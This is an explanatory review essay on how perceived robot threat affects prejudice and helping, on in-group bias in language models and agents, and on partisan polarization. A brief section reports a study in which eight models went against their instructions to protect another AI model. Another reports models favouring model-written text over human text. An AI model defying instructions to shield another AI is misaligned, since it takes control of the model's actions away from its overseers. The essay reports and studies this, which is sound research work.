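Jackson and colleagues report evidence against their own hypothesis. In data from 37 countries, those that automated fastest over 42 years also had larger increases in open prejudice, partly because of rising unemployment. Other researchers have found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support restricting immigration. These patterns concern real jobs and votes, but they do not prove that robots caused the prejudice, because automation coincides with many other changes in a country.

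*Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2024) adds experimental evidence for the same view. Its eight studies, published in a Chinese psychology journal in 2025, test whether people who feel threatened by robots become less willing to help others. Xu and colleagues start from the idea that robots make people anxious about the future of humanity. Such collective anxiety can lead to cooperation, as it sometimes does after disasters. They expected the opposite with robots because people think robots make jobs scarce, and because robots threaten some workers much more than others, which makes people less likely to feel that they are all in it together.

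Two studies used European surveys from 2012 and 2017, each with more than 26,000 respondents. In the 2012 survey, people who felt more threatened by robots were less supportive of humanitarian aid, even among people in the same country. The analysis of the 2017 survey is less informative than its size suggests, because it compared each respondent's feelings about robots with a charity score for their whole country. There were only 28 such scores, one for each member state.

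The experiments took place in China. In one, 270 people watched videos of robots that walked, carried boxes and held conversations, or of robots that failed at their tasks. In another, 270 people wrote about the threats they expected from robots or about ways in which robots would help. In both, the threatened participants expressed slightly less willingness to help others. The effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation, the same size as those of Jackson and colleagues but in the opposite direction. The first result just missed significance when the researchers controlled for how much people had enjoyed the videos, since people who are amused may also be more generous.

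The essay experiment compared several possible reasons for the effect. Worry about humanity's future explained the drop in helpfulness better than worry about one's own job, which no longer predicted the drop once the analysis included both. But participants rated their anxieties and their helpfulness one after the other, so this is weaker evidence than randomly assigning them to one kind of worry or the other would give.

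In the experiment most relevant to group relations, 400 people read an article about either robots taking human jobs or robots as a passing fad. They then named someone from a group they belonged to, or from one they did not, and rated how important it was to help that person. The threatening article lowered the ratings for outsiders from 4.26 to 3.76 out of 7 and made no difference for insiders. Xu and colleagues point out that people may have named their closest friends as insiders, whom they would help regardless of any threat from robots.

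One experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. After writing about robots, 161 university students each wrote a letter of encouragement to children in poor, remote areas. The average length was 72 in the threatened group and 121 in the other. Individual lengths varied so much that the difference was only just significant, and longer letters are not necessarily kinder.

The key test in each of the five experiments, including one on people's moral comparisons, produced a p-value between 0.02 and 0.05, close to the usual 0.05 cut-off for significance. Real effects tend to produce a wider spread, with some values far below the cut-off, so five successes out of five are less convincing than they appear. An independent replication with a larger sample would be more informative than a sixth experiment of the same size. Jackson and colleagues have two stronger results, from the job ratings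 and the prompts, but those designs have the most obvious alternative explanations.

### Could both be right?

The table compares the main experiments. The first result in each row comes from the participants who thought about the robots in the second column.

| Experiment | Robots in mind | Comparison | Measure | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues, articles | Taking over more jobs | A passing fad | Outgroups unwanted as neighbours (0 to 4) | 0.38 and 0.59 |
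| Jackson and colleagues, job ratings | A humanoid robot as a candidate | No robots | Approval of outgroups (1 to 100) | 7.7 points higher with robots |
| Jackson and colleagues, pay | Robots in the community | No robots | Pay gap between White and Black recipients | $1.29 and $4.67 |
| Xu and colleagues, videos | Capable robots | Clumsy robots | Wish to help others (1 to 7) | 5.20 and 5.44 |
| Xu and colleagues, essays | Threats from robots | Help from robots | Readiness to help in everyday situations (1 to 7) | 4.86 and 5.11 |
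| Xu and colleagues, articles | Taking human jobs | A passing fad | Importance of helping an outsider (1 to 7) | 3.76 and 4.26 |

Xu and colleagues think the findings may differ because being aware of robots affects people differently from feeling threatened by them. The comparison groups partly support this. Most of the American experiments compared participants who thought about robots with participants who did not, while the Chinese experiments had everyone think about robots and varied only how threatening the robots seemed. Both findings could therefore hold if merely thinking about robots makes people feel alike and a more frightening portrayal makes them less generous.

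Awareness without threat can't be the whole explanation, because both teams also ran article experiments with nearly the same design. Americans who read that robots were taking jobs became slightly more tolerant, even though the article was hardly reassuring, while Chinese participants became less helpful towards outsiders.

The articles differ mainly in what they measured. Jackson and colleagues asked about categories of people, such as immigrants, and participants could express tolerance without giving anything up. Xu and colleagues asked about helping, which takes time or effort, although most of their participants only said what they would do. A person might feel closer to humanity and still have less energy to help strangers.

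The two teams also meant different people by "outsiders". A reminder that all humans are alike can help immigrants, whom some people exclude for being foreign. But participants in the Wuhan study could choose their own outsider, such as a disliked colleague from another department. The reminder can do little for that colleague, whom nobody had excluded for seeming less than human.

Finally, the samples differ in country and period. The American data date from 2019 or earlier, when most people could only imagine having a humanoid co-worker. Xu and colleagues submitted their paper in December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. Either difference could matter, but neither team compared countries or periods. The European surveys agree with the Chinese results despite being older than the American experiments.

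The Chinese essay experiment came closest to testing the American explanation. Xu and colleagues measured panhumanism with much the same question as Jackson and colleagues, asking people to choose between pairs of circles that represent themselves and humanity and overlap to different degrees. Panhumanism did not explain the effect of threat on helping, and the estimate leaned slightly towards less unity. But the comparison group had written about helpful robots, so we can't tell what would have happened if nobody had mentioned robots. A better test would assign people in both countries to think about threatening robots, harmless robots or no robots, and then measure their prejudice and what they give up to help a stranger.

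Both teams also suggest that the effect of feeling threatened depends largely on whether people see robots as a group. Jackson and colleagues think that humanoid robots on a production line might bring humans together because the robots look like a social group, while self-checkout tills might not have this effect. People who lose work to such inconspicuous machines may not know the cause and may blame immigrants instead. Xu and colleagues propose that because people do not think of robots as having full minds, they cannot really treat them as opponents, and so take out their anxiety on other humans.

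Neither proposal has been tested directly, but both have the same unsettling implication for politics. AI systems with seats, votes and recognisable positions would look much more like a group than a till does. If the proposals are right, giving AI systems a political role could shift resentment from human minorities to the AI systems. The division between humans and machines would then make humans more united, but it might also set them against the machines.

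People can be attached to their own group without wishing others harm, so humans could unite without becoming hostile to AI systems. But Xu and colleagues consider it nearly settled that feeling threatened by robots worsens people's attitudes to robots, including their trust and their support for further research. Participants in the American pay experiment gave bonuses to robots as well as people, so the experiment could have shown whether solidarity among humans comes at the machines' expense, but Jackson and colleagues only compared the humans' bonuses with each other.

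## Do AI systems favour other AI systems over humans?

Humans and AI systems can only split into two camps if AI systems also treat themselves as a group. Asking a chatbot which side it is on reveals little, because a language model can give either answer on request. Researchers have instead examined the sentences that models write, how AI agents treat each other, and how models choose between human and machine work. Most of these experiments found some bias, but often not the kind that a human/AI divide would require.

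### Sentences about "us" and "them"

For *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are" from each of 77 language models. The models included GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which newer models have since overtaken. A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

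The main results come from 56 models that could continue a sentence from just its two opening words, "We are" or "They are". The odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115 percent higher after "They are". For example, if 40 percent of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 56 percent of the "We are" sentences would be. Only four models showed no bias in positive sentences, and only six showed none in negative ones.

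Hu and colleagues ran the same analysis on web pages of the kind developers use to train language models. The odds there were 68 and 70 percent higher, and most of the models did not differ reliably from this human average. The models seem to have learned the bias from their training text.

To test this, the researchers gave three older model families extra training on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The bias in positive sentences rose from 86 to 361 percent and the bias in negative sentences from 83 to 550 percent. They then repeated the training on a small model with some sentences removed from the posts. Removing half of the positive sentences about "us", or half of the negative ones about "them", changed little. Removing all the sentences of both kinds brought the bias down to about the original model's level or below.

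Developers train chatbots further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters like. Models with this training tended to show less bias, but part of the difference may come from the prompts. Most chat models needed a longer prompt that included a random sentence from the web, and the few models that could handle both the shorter and longer prompts gave mixed results.

The bias also appeared in real conversations with chatbots. In about 25,000 sentences from two public collections, the odds of a positive sentence were 80 percent higher when the model wrote "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 57 percent higher when it wrote "They are". For the users, the figures were 86 and 158 percent, so they were considerably more negative about "them" than the models were.

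However, the "we" in these sentences is rarely a group of machines. One model continued "We are" with "a group of talented young people", and a model trained on Republican posts wrote about "the evil Democrats". A language model continues a text as its likely author would, and that author is nearly always human. In the chatbot conversations, many of the sentences probably came from letters or advertisements that users had asked for. The study is good evidence that models reproduce the way people write about groups, but it did not test whether a model places itself in a group with other AI systems. A negative sentence about "them" also has no material consequences for anyone, so it is weaker evidence of hostility than an allocation of money would be.

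### Agents with invented labels

Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, studied how language model agents behave towards each other. Each simulation had 20 agents running on the same language model, split into two groups of ten with invented, meaningless names, Kappa and Tilon. In each of 500 turns, the program paired one agent with another at random, and the agent could compliment its partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, criticise, or gossip about somebody else. Every agent had a trust score from 0 to 1 for every other agent, which fixed rules raised after friendly actions and lowered after hostile ones. Lee ran 20 simulations per condition for each of six model families.

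When the agents could see the labels, all six models directed more friendly actions at their own group than at the other. Qwen3 had the strongest bias. Its agents were about 15 percentage points more likely to compliment a member of their own group than an outsider, and about 16 points more likely to cooperate. In two consecutive turns, a Kappa agent met a Tilon agent and another Kappa agent, both of whom it trusted equally. It gave the Tilon agent a plain greeting but told the other Kappa agent that it appreciated its "willingness to engage in constructive dialogue".

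After 500 turns, agents trusted their own group more than the other by 0.014 to 0.100, depending on the model. These gaps depend heavily on the rules of the simulation, because a compliment raised trust on both sides and the agents saw their trust scores every turn. The agents' choice of whom to compliment is a more direct measure of the models' behaviour.

The bias was absent when the labels were hidden, which Lee interprets as evidence that a group membership has to be salient before it matters. But agents in that condition did not know which group their partner belonged to, so they could not have favoured their own. A better test of salience is the condition in which agents saw their own label and their partner's, but no labels in the list of trust scores. This cut the number of labels per turn from 21 to two, and the bias fell to between 34 and 80 percent of its previous size, as self-categorization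 theory would predict. Two labels per turn were still enough to produce some bias in every model.

Lee also made friendly actions scarce by letting agents cooperate or offer alliances only twice in every ten of their turns. The bias did not grow significantly in any of the six models, and its average was lower in all of them. If groups become hostile because they compete for scarce things, as Sherif thought, the bias should have grown, but this is a weak test of his theory because the two groups were not competing for a prize. The limit also reduced the number of actions through which trust could build up.

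No model criticised or gossiped more when the labels were visible. The agents were friendlier to their own group and more often neutral towards the other, which is ingroup favouritism without outgroup hostility. Abbink and Harris found the same pattern among most of their participants in Bangkok when the groups were artificial. Lee notes that an auditor who only counted friendly and hostile actions would miss the bias, because it lay in who received the friendly ones. An AI member of the electricity board could similarly be polite to everyone and still second only its allies' proposals.

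The six models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Lee did not test the much larger commercial systems. The prompt was also short and mentioned the two groups near the top, so the models might have taken them as a hint about what was expected. Critics raised the same objection to Tajfel's experiments. When Lee repeated the simulations and recorded a one-sentence reason for every action, agents with visible labels mentioned the groups in 7 to 31 percent of their reasons. This suggests the agents had at least processed the labels, though a model's stated reason may not be the actual cause of its choice.

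### Allocating points to agents and to humans

Unlike those two experiments, *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) set AI systems against people, using a version of Tajfel's allocation task. The researchers told 64 AI agents that they were students at the same school. In one condition, they divided the agents into two groups at random. In the other, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group was entirely human, although no humans took part.

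Each agent distributed points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Column 7 was neutral, and lower numbers favoured the agent's own group. The three kinds of table differed in how much the other group lost for each point the agent's own group gained. The results below are the average columns chosen when one recipient came from each group.

| Loss to the other group per point gained | Other group made up of agents | Other group made up of humans |
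|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| About 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.95 |

Agents clearly favoured their own group when the other group was also made up of agents. In the table with equal gains and losses, column 4 gave 15 points to the agent's own group and 9 to the other. Agents stayed close to the middle when both recipients came from the same group. They also showed no bias when dividing points between an agent and a human, but only if they believed the other group really was human.

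Unlike Tajfel's best-known table, these tables cannot show whether an agent would accept a lower payment for its own group to widen its lead over the other, because column 1 always gave the agent's group both its highest payment and its widest lead. Agents shifted their choices less towards their own group when this took more from the other group. An agent that only wanted the widest lead would have chosen column 1 every time, so the results look more like favouritism than hostility.

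Wang and colleagues propose that models absorb the habit of favouring "us" from human text, but also learn a norm of treating humans fairly, which takes effect when a model recognises that it is dealing with a human. The averages in the last column are at or just below 7, so the agents treated humans about as well as their own group and no better. This suggests that any such norm calls for equal treatment, since a rule of putting humans first would have pushed the averages above 7.

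The experiment cannot confirm this explanation because it changed only the description of the other group. The agents were playing students, and a student would not normally need to be told that the students in the other group are human. This unusual remark may have hinted that the test was about fairness to humans. The researchers could check this by giving the agents a different surprising fact about the group, such as that all its members were left-handed, and seeing whether the bias remained.

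In the condition without humans, the agents favoured one half of a set of AI agents over the other, although the division was random. If they had a sense of belonging together as AI systems, it was not strong enough to prevent this, just as belonging to the same species did not stop Tajfel's schoolboys from favouring "overestimators".

### Choosing text that a model wrote

In the allocation task, the agents knew which recipients were supposed to be human. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, studied choices made without any mention of authorship. They took 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a human-written description. Five language models then wrote descriptions of the same items. For the products, the models worked from a list of facts taken from the human advertisement, so both versions described the same features.

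The same five models then acted as buyers or advisers. They saw two descriptions, one by a human and one by a model, and had to recommend one product, paper or film. Each pair appeared once in each order, because some models tend to choose whatever comes first. Human research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often each chose the item that a model had described.

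| Item | Writer | Chosen by models | Chosen by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The human choices help rule out the simplest explanation, that models write better descriptions. If they did, humans should have preferred the models' descriptions too, but for products humans mostly chose the human version. However, the comparison included only 13 people, six for each kind of item. Humans may also look for different things in an advertisement, such as charm instead of completeness, and the models' criteria are not obviously the wrong ones.

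Laurito and colleagues call this a potential form of discrimination against humans as a class, but they note that the models might be reacting to something narrower. Human writing often contains signs of the author's social class, nationality or education, and the models might be reacting against some of those signs instead of against humans in general. The researchers also expect the bias to help people who write with an AI system's assistance. If so, the bias depends on the style of the writing and not on whether the writer is human. For example, the models would favour a tenant who had a chatbot rewrite her complaint to the electricity board over one who wrote her own.

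*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) also tested whether models favour their own writing over that of other models. It compared how often each model chose its own descriptions with how often it would be expected to, given how popular those descriptions were with the other models and how often it chose model-written text in general. Models chose their own descriptions 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The model that wrote a description was also the one that chose it most often in only 4 of 15 cases. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models from the same company, did not particularly favour each other's descriptions either.

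The analysis would almost certainly have detected a five-point advantage, but it could easily have missed one of two or three points. Żatuchin declares that the question bears on the company he runs, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. The analysis uses the original public data, so others can check it.

All five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them at least 77 percent of the time. One possible reason is familiarity. Żatuchin's review of research on models that grade other models' answers includes a study by Wataoka and colleagues, in which models gave higher scores to text that was predictable to them, whoever had written it. This resembles the bias towards familiar colours in Köster and colleagues' simulation. Such a preference does not require a sense of belonging to a group, and the models would have it even if they could not tell that a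 machine had written the text.

Labels seem to have a separate effect. According to Żatuchin's review, Chae and colleagues (2026) found that merely labelling an answer as a model's own changed the score the model gave it. An experiment could add true and false labels to Laurito's descriptions. If models still chose the model-written version when it was labelled with a human's name, they would be favouring its style. If they switched to whichever version was labelled "AI", that would be better evidence of a group bias.

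### Protecting another model

Potter and colleagues tested eight models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). All eight went against their instructions to protect another AI model, though nobody had asked them to. The tendency was stronger when the other model had been cooperative.

This result looks more like loyalty than any other result on AI systems, because the models gave up their assigned goal to protect another model. The role of cooperation suggests something like the reciprocity that partly explains favouritism among humans. But the models also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative, so reciprocity cannot be the full explanation.

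A post on a Duke University blog, *im sorry hal i cant say that* (2026), suggests two other explanations. Models may have absorbed ideas about loyalty and survival from human writing, which includes many stories about friends who refuse to betray each other. Alternatively, training models not to cause harm may extend too far, so that a model treats deleting another AI as a harm to avoid. Neither explanation has been tested, and neither requires a model to see other AI systems as its own group. To show that a model does see them that way, an experiment would have to put a human colleague's job or an ordinary computer program in the same danger. If the model protected the colleague as readily as the AI, it would be protecting partners in general.

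### Imitation, a trained rule or a group identity

The simplest reading of these findings is that models imitate human text. Imitation best explains the results on sentences, where the bias was close to that of human writing and changed when Hu and colleagues changed the training text. It also plausibly explains the behaviour of the Kappa and Tilon agents, since stories about two named groups are often about rivalry. But it does not easily explain the choices of products and papers. If models had simply copied human preferences, they would have chosen the human advertisements more often, as the research assistants did. The models' familiarity with their own kind of prose fits those results better.

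A trained rule of treating humans well could explain the even split in the allocation task, and perhaps the smaller bias of chat models. Models with such a rule could still prefer model-written text, because the rule would not apply to human authors who aren't identified as human. Together, the two findings suggest that AI systems might treat people fairly when they are known to be human, but disadvantage them when judging text without knowing who wrote it. This is an inference from separate experiments with different models, but it would be easy to test by telling the models which descriptions humans had written.

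The third reading is that AI systems have a stable group identity and see themselves as members of a class that excludes humans. This would matter most for politics, because a group with a shared identity can pursue its interests across many issues. However, this reading has the least support. The allocation task showed no bias against a group described as human, the sentences were mostly about human groups, and the preference for model-written text did not depend on knowing who wrote it. The protection of other models is consistent with a shared identity, but it is equally consistent with the simpler explanations.

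### What could count as an AI system's own group?

Better experiments would still have to define an AI system's "self". Suppose the same language model holds an AI seat on the electricity board and also helps several human members write their speeches. If the AI member votes against one of those humans, it is unclear whether the vote counts as opposing an outsider or itself.

A model's self could be a single conversation. A model can run thousands of conversations at once, and one usually has no access to the others. On this view, another copy of the same model is a stranger. Lee's agents behaved much as if this were true. All 20 agents in every simulation ran on the same model, but Kappa agents still favoured Kappa agents over Tilon agents. Nobody had told them they were copies, so the result does not show what they would have done if they had known.

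A model might also identify with its persona, the character it is instructed to play. Wang's agents were students, and Lee's each had a personality such as "diplomatic and fair". An AI member instructed to represent the tenants would probably write "we" and mean the tenants, including the human ones. This kind of identity could be strong without dividing humans from AI systems. It would also last only until somebody rewrote the instructions, whereas human loyalties are usually harder to change.

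The self could also be the model, including all its copies and characters. Loyalty at this level would require a model to recognise its own work or its copies, and Żatuchin cites two studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. Other research in his review found that models rate answers from closely related models, such as other versions from the same developer, 3 to 12 percentage points more favourably. Related models tend to write alike, so familiarity might also explain this. If AI systems were loyal only to their own model or its relatives, systems from competing companies would be outsiders to each other, and the board might contain several small AI groups instead of one.

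A divide between humans and AI systems would arise only from an identity that included all AI systems. The experimental finding closest to this in scope is the preference for model-written text, which models from four different developers shared. But humans who could produce the same prose also benefited from that preference, whereas members of an outgroup usually cannot join the ingroup by having a letter rewritten.

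Loyalties that change with the situation do not by themselves show that a model lacks a social identity, since the identity that is salient to a person also changes. But a person brings the same memories to each situation, and other people remember how that person behaved last time. A model starts a conversation with what it learned in training and any notes its operators have stored for it. If it shows opposite loyalties in two conversations, there may therefore be little connecting them that would make this a case of one group member changing sides.

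In a convincing test, researchers would ask the same model to divide a useful resource, such as computing time, between a human and an AI recipient in many separate conversations. They would independently vary whether the recipient ran on the same model as the allocator, had the same assigned role and agreed with it. They would also reword the instructions to check that no single phrase produced the result. If AI recipients received more in every combination, even when this harmed the allocator's assigned task, group identity would be the most plausible explanation. If the shared role mattered most, the persona would be a more likely explanation. None of the experiments above separated these possibilities.

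AI systems could act alike without any such identity. Copies of one model tend to respond to the same proposal in similar ways, so three AI members of the board might vote together on most issues without considering one another. Their votes would still fit the labels "human" and "AI", which could make those labels salient to the human members.

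## How does political disagreement turn into dislike of the other side?

If the AI members of an electricity board usually voted against lower household bills, residents might come to dislike them for those votes or simply for being machines. Researchers could not tell which reason applied from the votes alone.

Political scientists have argued for more than a decade about why people dislike the other party. On the identity account, belonging to a party is like supporting a team, and people dislike the other side simply for being the other side. On the substance account, people dislike the positions they expect the other side to hold, and they use the party label mainly to infer those positions. If the identity account also applied to humans and AI systems, the label "AI" would matter most, whereas if the substance account applied, conflicting interests would matter more than the label.

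### How partisan dislike grew in the United States

Most of the evidence comes from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey in which Americans rate the parties on a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100. Iyengar and colleagues (2012) found that people's ratings of their own party stayed around 70 degrees for three decades, while their average rating of the other party fell by about 15 degrees between 1988 and 2008, to just above 30. For comparison, Republicans gave gay men and lesbians an average of 42, and Democrats gave big business 51.

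The gap grew from 24 degrees in 1980 to 51 in 2020 (Tyler and Iyengar, 2023, *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*). The share of partisans who gave the other party the lowest possible rating of 0 rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 40 percent in 2020.

Tyler and Iyengar also checked whether the ANES itself exaggerates the trend. Strong partisans are more likely to take part in it, and they are more polarized. Tyler and Iyengar recalculated the gap using the smaller share of strong partisans in the General Social Survey, which asks fewer political questions. The increase since 1978 shrank only from 30.9 to 29.3 degrees. ANES respondents also answer some 70 political questions before they reach the thermometer, which might remind them which side they are on. To test this, the researchers gave 1,000 people either about 40 political questions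 or a survey on phones, food and leisure, and found that the political questions did not widen the gap.

The survey's format affected the ratings. The ANES interviewed everyone in person until 2012, when it added online interviews, and it dropped in-person interviews in 2020 because of the pandemic. According to Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), people who complete the survey on their own rate the other party 6 to 8 degrees lower than people who talk to an interviewer. Among people who spoke to an interviewer, the average rating of the other party was 48 in 1978, 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. So the decline is real, but the 2020 gap overstates it somewhat. The online answers may still be more honest, in which case Americans in the 1980s also disliked the other party more than they admitted.

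Campaigns slightly increase dislike of the other party. When Iyengar and colleagues followed the same people through the 2008 presidential campaign, the gap between ratings of the two parties widened by about 2 percent of the scale, and by about 4 percent in the states with the most intense campaigning. The *Election 2024 Report* found no difference in affective polarization before and after the election, so the dislike does not necessarily fade after the vote.

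Good Authority cautions against treating a cold rating of the other party as hatred. The rating may also reflect feelings about the party's leaders more than its voters. In 1980 and 1982, when the ANES asked about both, Americans rated the other party's supporters about 5 degrees warmer than the party itself. Similarly, people might rate "AI" more coldly than a particular AI board member.

### Britain and other democracies

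Dislike between parties has followed different trends in the United States and Britain, so party membership alone does not explain its growth. In 1960, 12 percent of British Conservatives and 3 percent of Labour supporters said they would be displeased if their child married a supporter of the other party, while hardly any Americans minded. By 2008, 27 percent of American Republicans and 20 percent of Democrats said they would be upset, compared with 10 percent of British Conservatives and 19 percent of Labour supporters.

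The stereotypes changed in the same way. In 1960, Americans were 6 percentage points more likely to call their own party's supporters intelligent than the other party's, and by 2008 the gap was 48 points. In Britain, it grew from 17 to 29 points. Iyengar and colleagues chose Britain as a demanding comparison because its parties' roots in social class might be expected to make them dislike each other more. The 1960 interviews were in person and the 2008 ones were online, which probably inflates the growth in both countries but does little to explain the difference between them.

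Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024), in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, compared twelve rich democracies over four decades and found that affective polarization grew most in the United States, grew less in five other countries and fell in six. Such comparisons need some care because surveys use different scales and most countries have more than two parties. *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies*, for example, converts all feeling thermometer ratings to a scale from 0 to 10 and uses measures designed for multiparty systems.

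These countries all had parties throughout, so the existence of party labels cannot explain why dislike grew in some and shrank in others. Something else must have changed, such as how far apart the parties stood, how closely party lined up with race and religion, or what campaigns and the media told people about their opponents.

### What people do with a party label

Feeling thermometers record what people say, so Iyengar and Westwood (2015) ran four studies to find out how partisans act. The first three studies in their paper, *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines*, used race as a point of comparison.

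The first study measured reactions that people find hard to control. About 2,000 adults sorted party symbols and words such as "wonderful" and "awful" as fast as they could. A Democrat who automatically prefers her own party will be quicker when Democratic symbols share a category with the good words. Democrats and Republicans differed by almost a full standard deviation on this test (d = 0.95), more than Black and white participants differed on a version about race (d = 0.61).

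On the ordinary thermometer, however, the difference between Democrats and Republicans was far larger (d = 1.72). People expressed more partisan feeling when they had time to think, whereas with race, researchers usually worry that people hide their prejudice when they can. Iyengar and Westwood attribute this difference to social norms, which they say discourage open racial prejudice but not open contempt for the other party. No strong norm discourages contempt for machines either, so if hostility to AI systems developed, people would have little reason to hide it.

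The second study was the scholarship experiment from the first section, in which about 80 percent of partisans chose the applicant from their own party. Its 1,021 participants each read two CVs, and the only sign of party was one extracurricular activity, president of the Young Democrats or Young Republicans. Some participants compared a Black student with a white one instead, and only the Black participants favoured their own group. The Black student was the choice of 73 percent of Black participants and 56 percent of white participants, and most white participants chose the white student only when he had the better grades.

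The party effect does not distinguish between the two accounts. The president of the Young Republicans has probably argued for Republican policies in public, and a Democrat might turn him down for what he wants to do rather than for his party label. Klar and colleagues found that people mind politically active in-laws much more than indifferent ones, which suggests that political activity matters as well as party.

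A choice between two students also cannot show whether partisans were rewarding a member of their own party or punishing an opponent. Iyengar and Westwood tested this in their fourth study, in which 1,252 people divided $10 with another player. Some of the other players had no stated party, which gave a neutral baseline similar to the unattached people in Bangkok. The table shows how much more or less participants gave compared with this baseline.

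| Game | Player from own party | Player from other party |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | $0.67 more | $0.63 less |
| Trust game | $0.30 more | $0.63 less |

Iyengar and Westwood conclude that animosity toward the other party matters more than favouritism toward one's own. In the trust game, the penalty for opposing partisans was about twice the bonus for fellow partisans, but in the dictator game, where strategy plays no part, the two were practically equal. The better summary is that partisans both favoured their own side and penalised the other, unlike most people in the artificial groups in Bangkok.

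As in the games with AI partners, players who gave less kept more, so the penalty does not show that partisans would pay to harm the other side.

### Team loyalty or disagreement?

The identity account has the longer record in this debate. In *Expressive Partisanship* (2015), Huddy, Mason and Aarøe measured party identity with several questions, including how often people say "we" when they talk about their party. This scale was a better predictor of campaign work than strong views on important issues. The researchers also had partisans read messages that threatened their party with defeat or reassured them of victory. People with a strong party identity became angrier at the threats and happier at the reassurances. People with strong and consistent policy views did not react more strongly than others, although the election result would presumably have decided whether they got their policies.

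Football supporters behave similarly, and they lose only pride when their team is defeated. But the messages were about winning and losing, which may favour people who think of politics as a contest. Campaign work also differs from dislike, and Bankert and Zingher (2026) note in *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?* that researchers increasingly accept that strong partisanship does not always produce hostility to the other party.

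In her 2018 book *Uncivil Agreement*, Mason argues that dislike grew as American party membership came to line up with religion, race and ideology. Party used to cut across these groups, so a Democrat might have gone to the same church as many Republicans. As the memberships lined up, a Democrat and a Republican became more likely to differ in all of them at once. Each election then put more of a person's identity at stake, and fewer people had friends on the other side who might have softened their view of it. In Fraune's mixed teams of humans and robots, by contrast, memberships cut across each other.

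Thermometer ratings of ideological groups offer some support for the identity account. If dislike of the other party came from policy disagreement, Americans should also have rated "liberals" and "conservatives" lower over time. Iyengar and colleagues found that ratings of both groups stayed roughly flat until 2008 while ratings of the opposing party fell. But the ideological labels may just have meant less to most people than the party names did.

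Their other evidence is weaker than they suggest. They compared how well policy views and strength of party identity predicted the gap between people's ratings of the two parties. Views on abortion, gay rights and gender equality made no detectable difference. Views on government spending and services did, and in 1988 the gap differed about as much between the least and most ideological partisans as between weak and strong party supporters. By 2004, strong identity had become the better predictor for Democrats and, by a smaller margin, for Republicans. Policy therefore seems to play more than a minor role. The analysis also used only people's own positions, whereas the substance account is about the distance between those positions and the ones people attribute to the other party. A moderate Democrat whose opinions stay the same may become colder towards Republicans because the Republican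 Party has moved.

Good Authority makes the same point about the long trend. The parties have offered increasingly different programmes, voters have noticed, and, as one would expect, they have become cooler towards the side they disagree with. On this view, part of what researchers call affective polarization is a reasonable response to politics.

### Experiments that varied party and policy separately

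People's party and policy positions usually go together, so researchers have tried to separate them in experiments. In *The Policy Basis of Measured Partisan Animosity in the United States*, Orr and Huber (2020) gave survey respondents descriptions of fictional people that mentioned their party, their policy positions, or both. Respondents who learned only the party clearly preferred members of their own. When they also learned the positions, party mattered much less, while the positions continued to matter. Orr and Huber concluded that much of what looks like dislike of a party is dislike of the policies people infer from the party label.

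Dias and Lelkes (2022) replied in *The Nature of Affective Polarization* that people also infer a person's party from some policy positions. Anybody who hears that a stranger wants to ban abortion, for example, will guess that the stranger is a Republican, so the estimated effect of policy may include a substantial effect of party. Dias and Lelkes therefore distinguished these "party-branded" positions from positions that don't signal a party. They concluded that party identity is the main source of the dislike, and that policy positions contribute largely because they signal party.

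Stating a person's party outright, as Orr and Huber did, does not fully remove this problem. A Republican who opposes abortion is a more typical Republican than one who supports it, so the position still carries information about the person's loyalty. Unbranded positions, on which the parties don't differ, avoid this difficulty, but they often concern issues few people care about, so mild dislike of someone who disagrees may show only that the issue is minor. The experiments are therefore better at showing that both party and policy matter than at measuring how much each contributes.

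### A chatbot with a party

A chatbot makes it easier to separate the effect of party from the effect of disagreement, because it can speak as a Democrat or a Republican and take any position while staying equally polite. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used one in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, a study of 1,983 American adults who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each participant chose an issue that mattered to them, such as the economy, gun policy or abortion, and wrote down their position. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then spoke as a member of the participant's own party or the other party and agreed or disagreed with that position for up to four exchanges. Kim and colleagues assigned the party and the stance independently and at random.

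The table shows how participants' answers after the conversations differed from those of people whose chatbot shared their party and agreed with them. Before the conversations, participants rated their own party an average of 47.5 degrees warmer than the other.

| Chatbot | Gap between ratings of the two parties (degrees) | Satisfaction with the conversation (1 to 5) | Willingness to discuss politics in future (1 to 5) |
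|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

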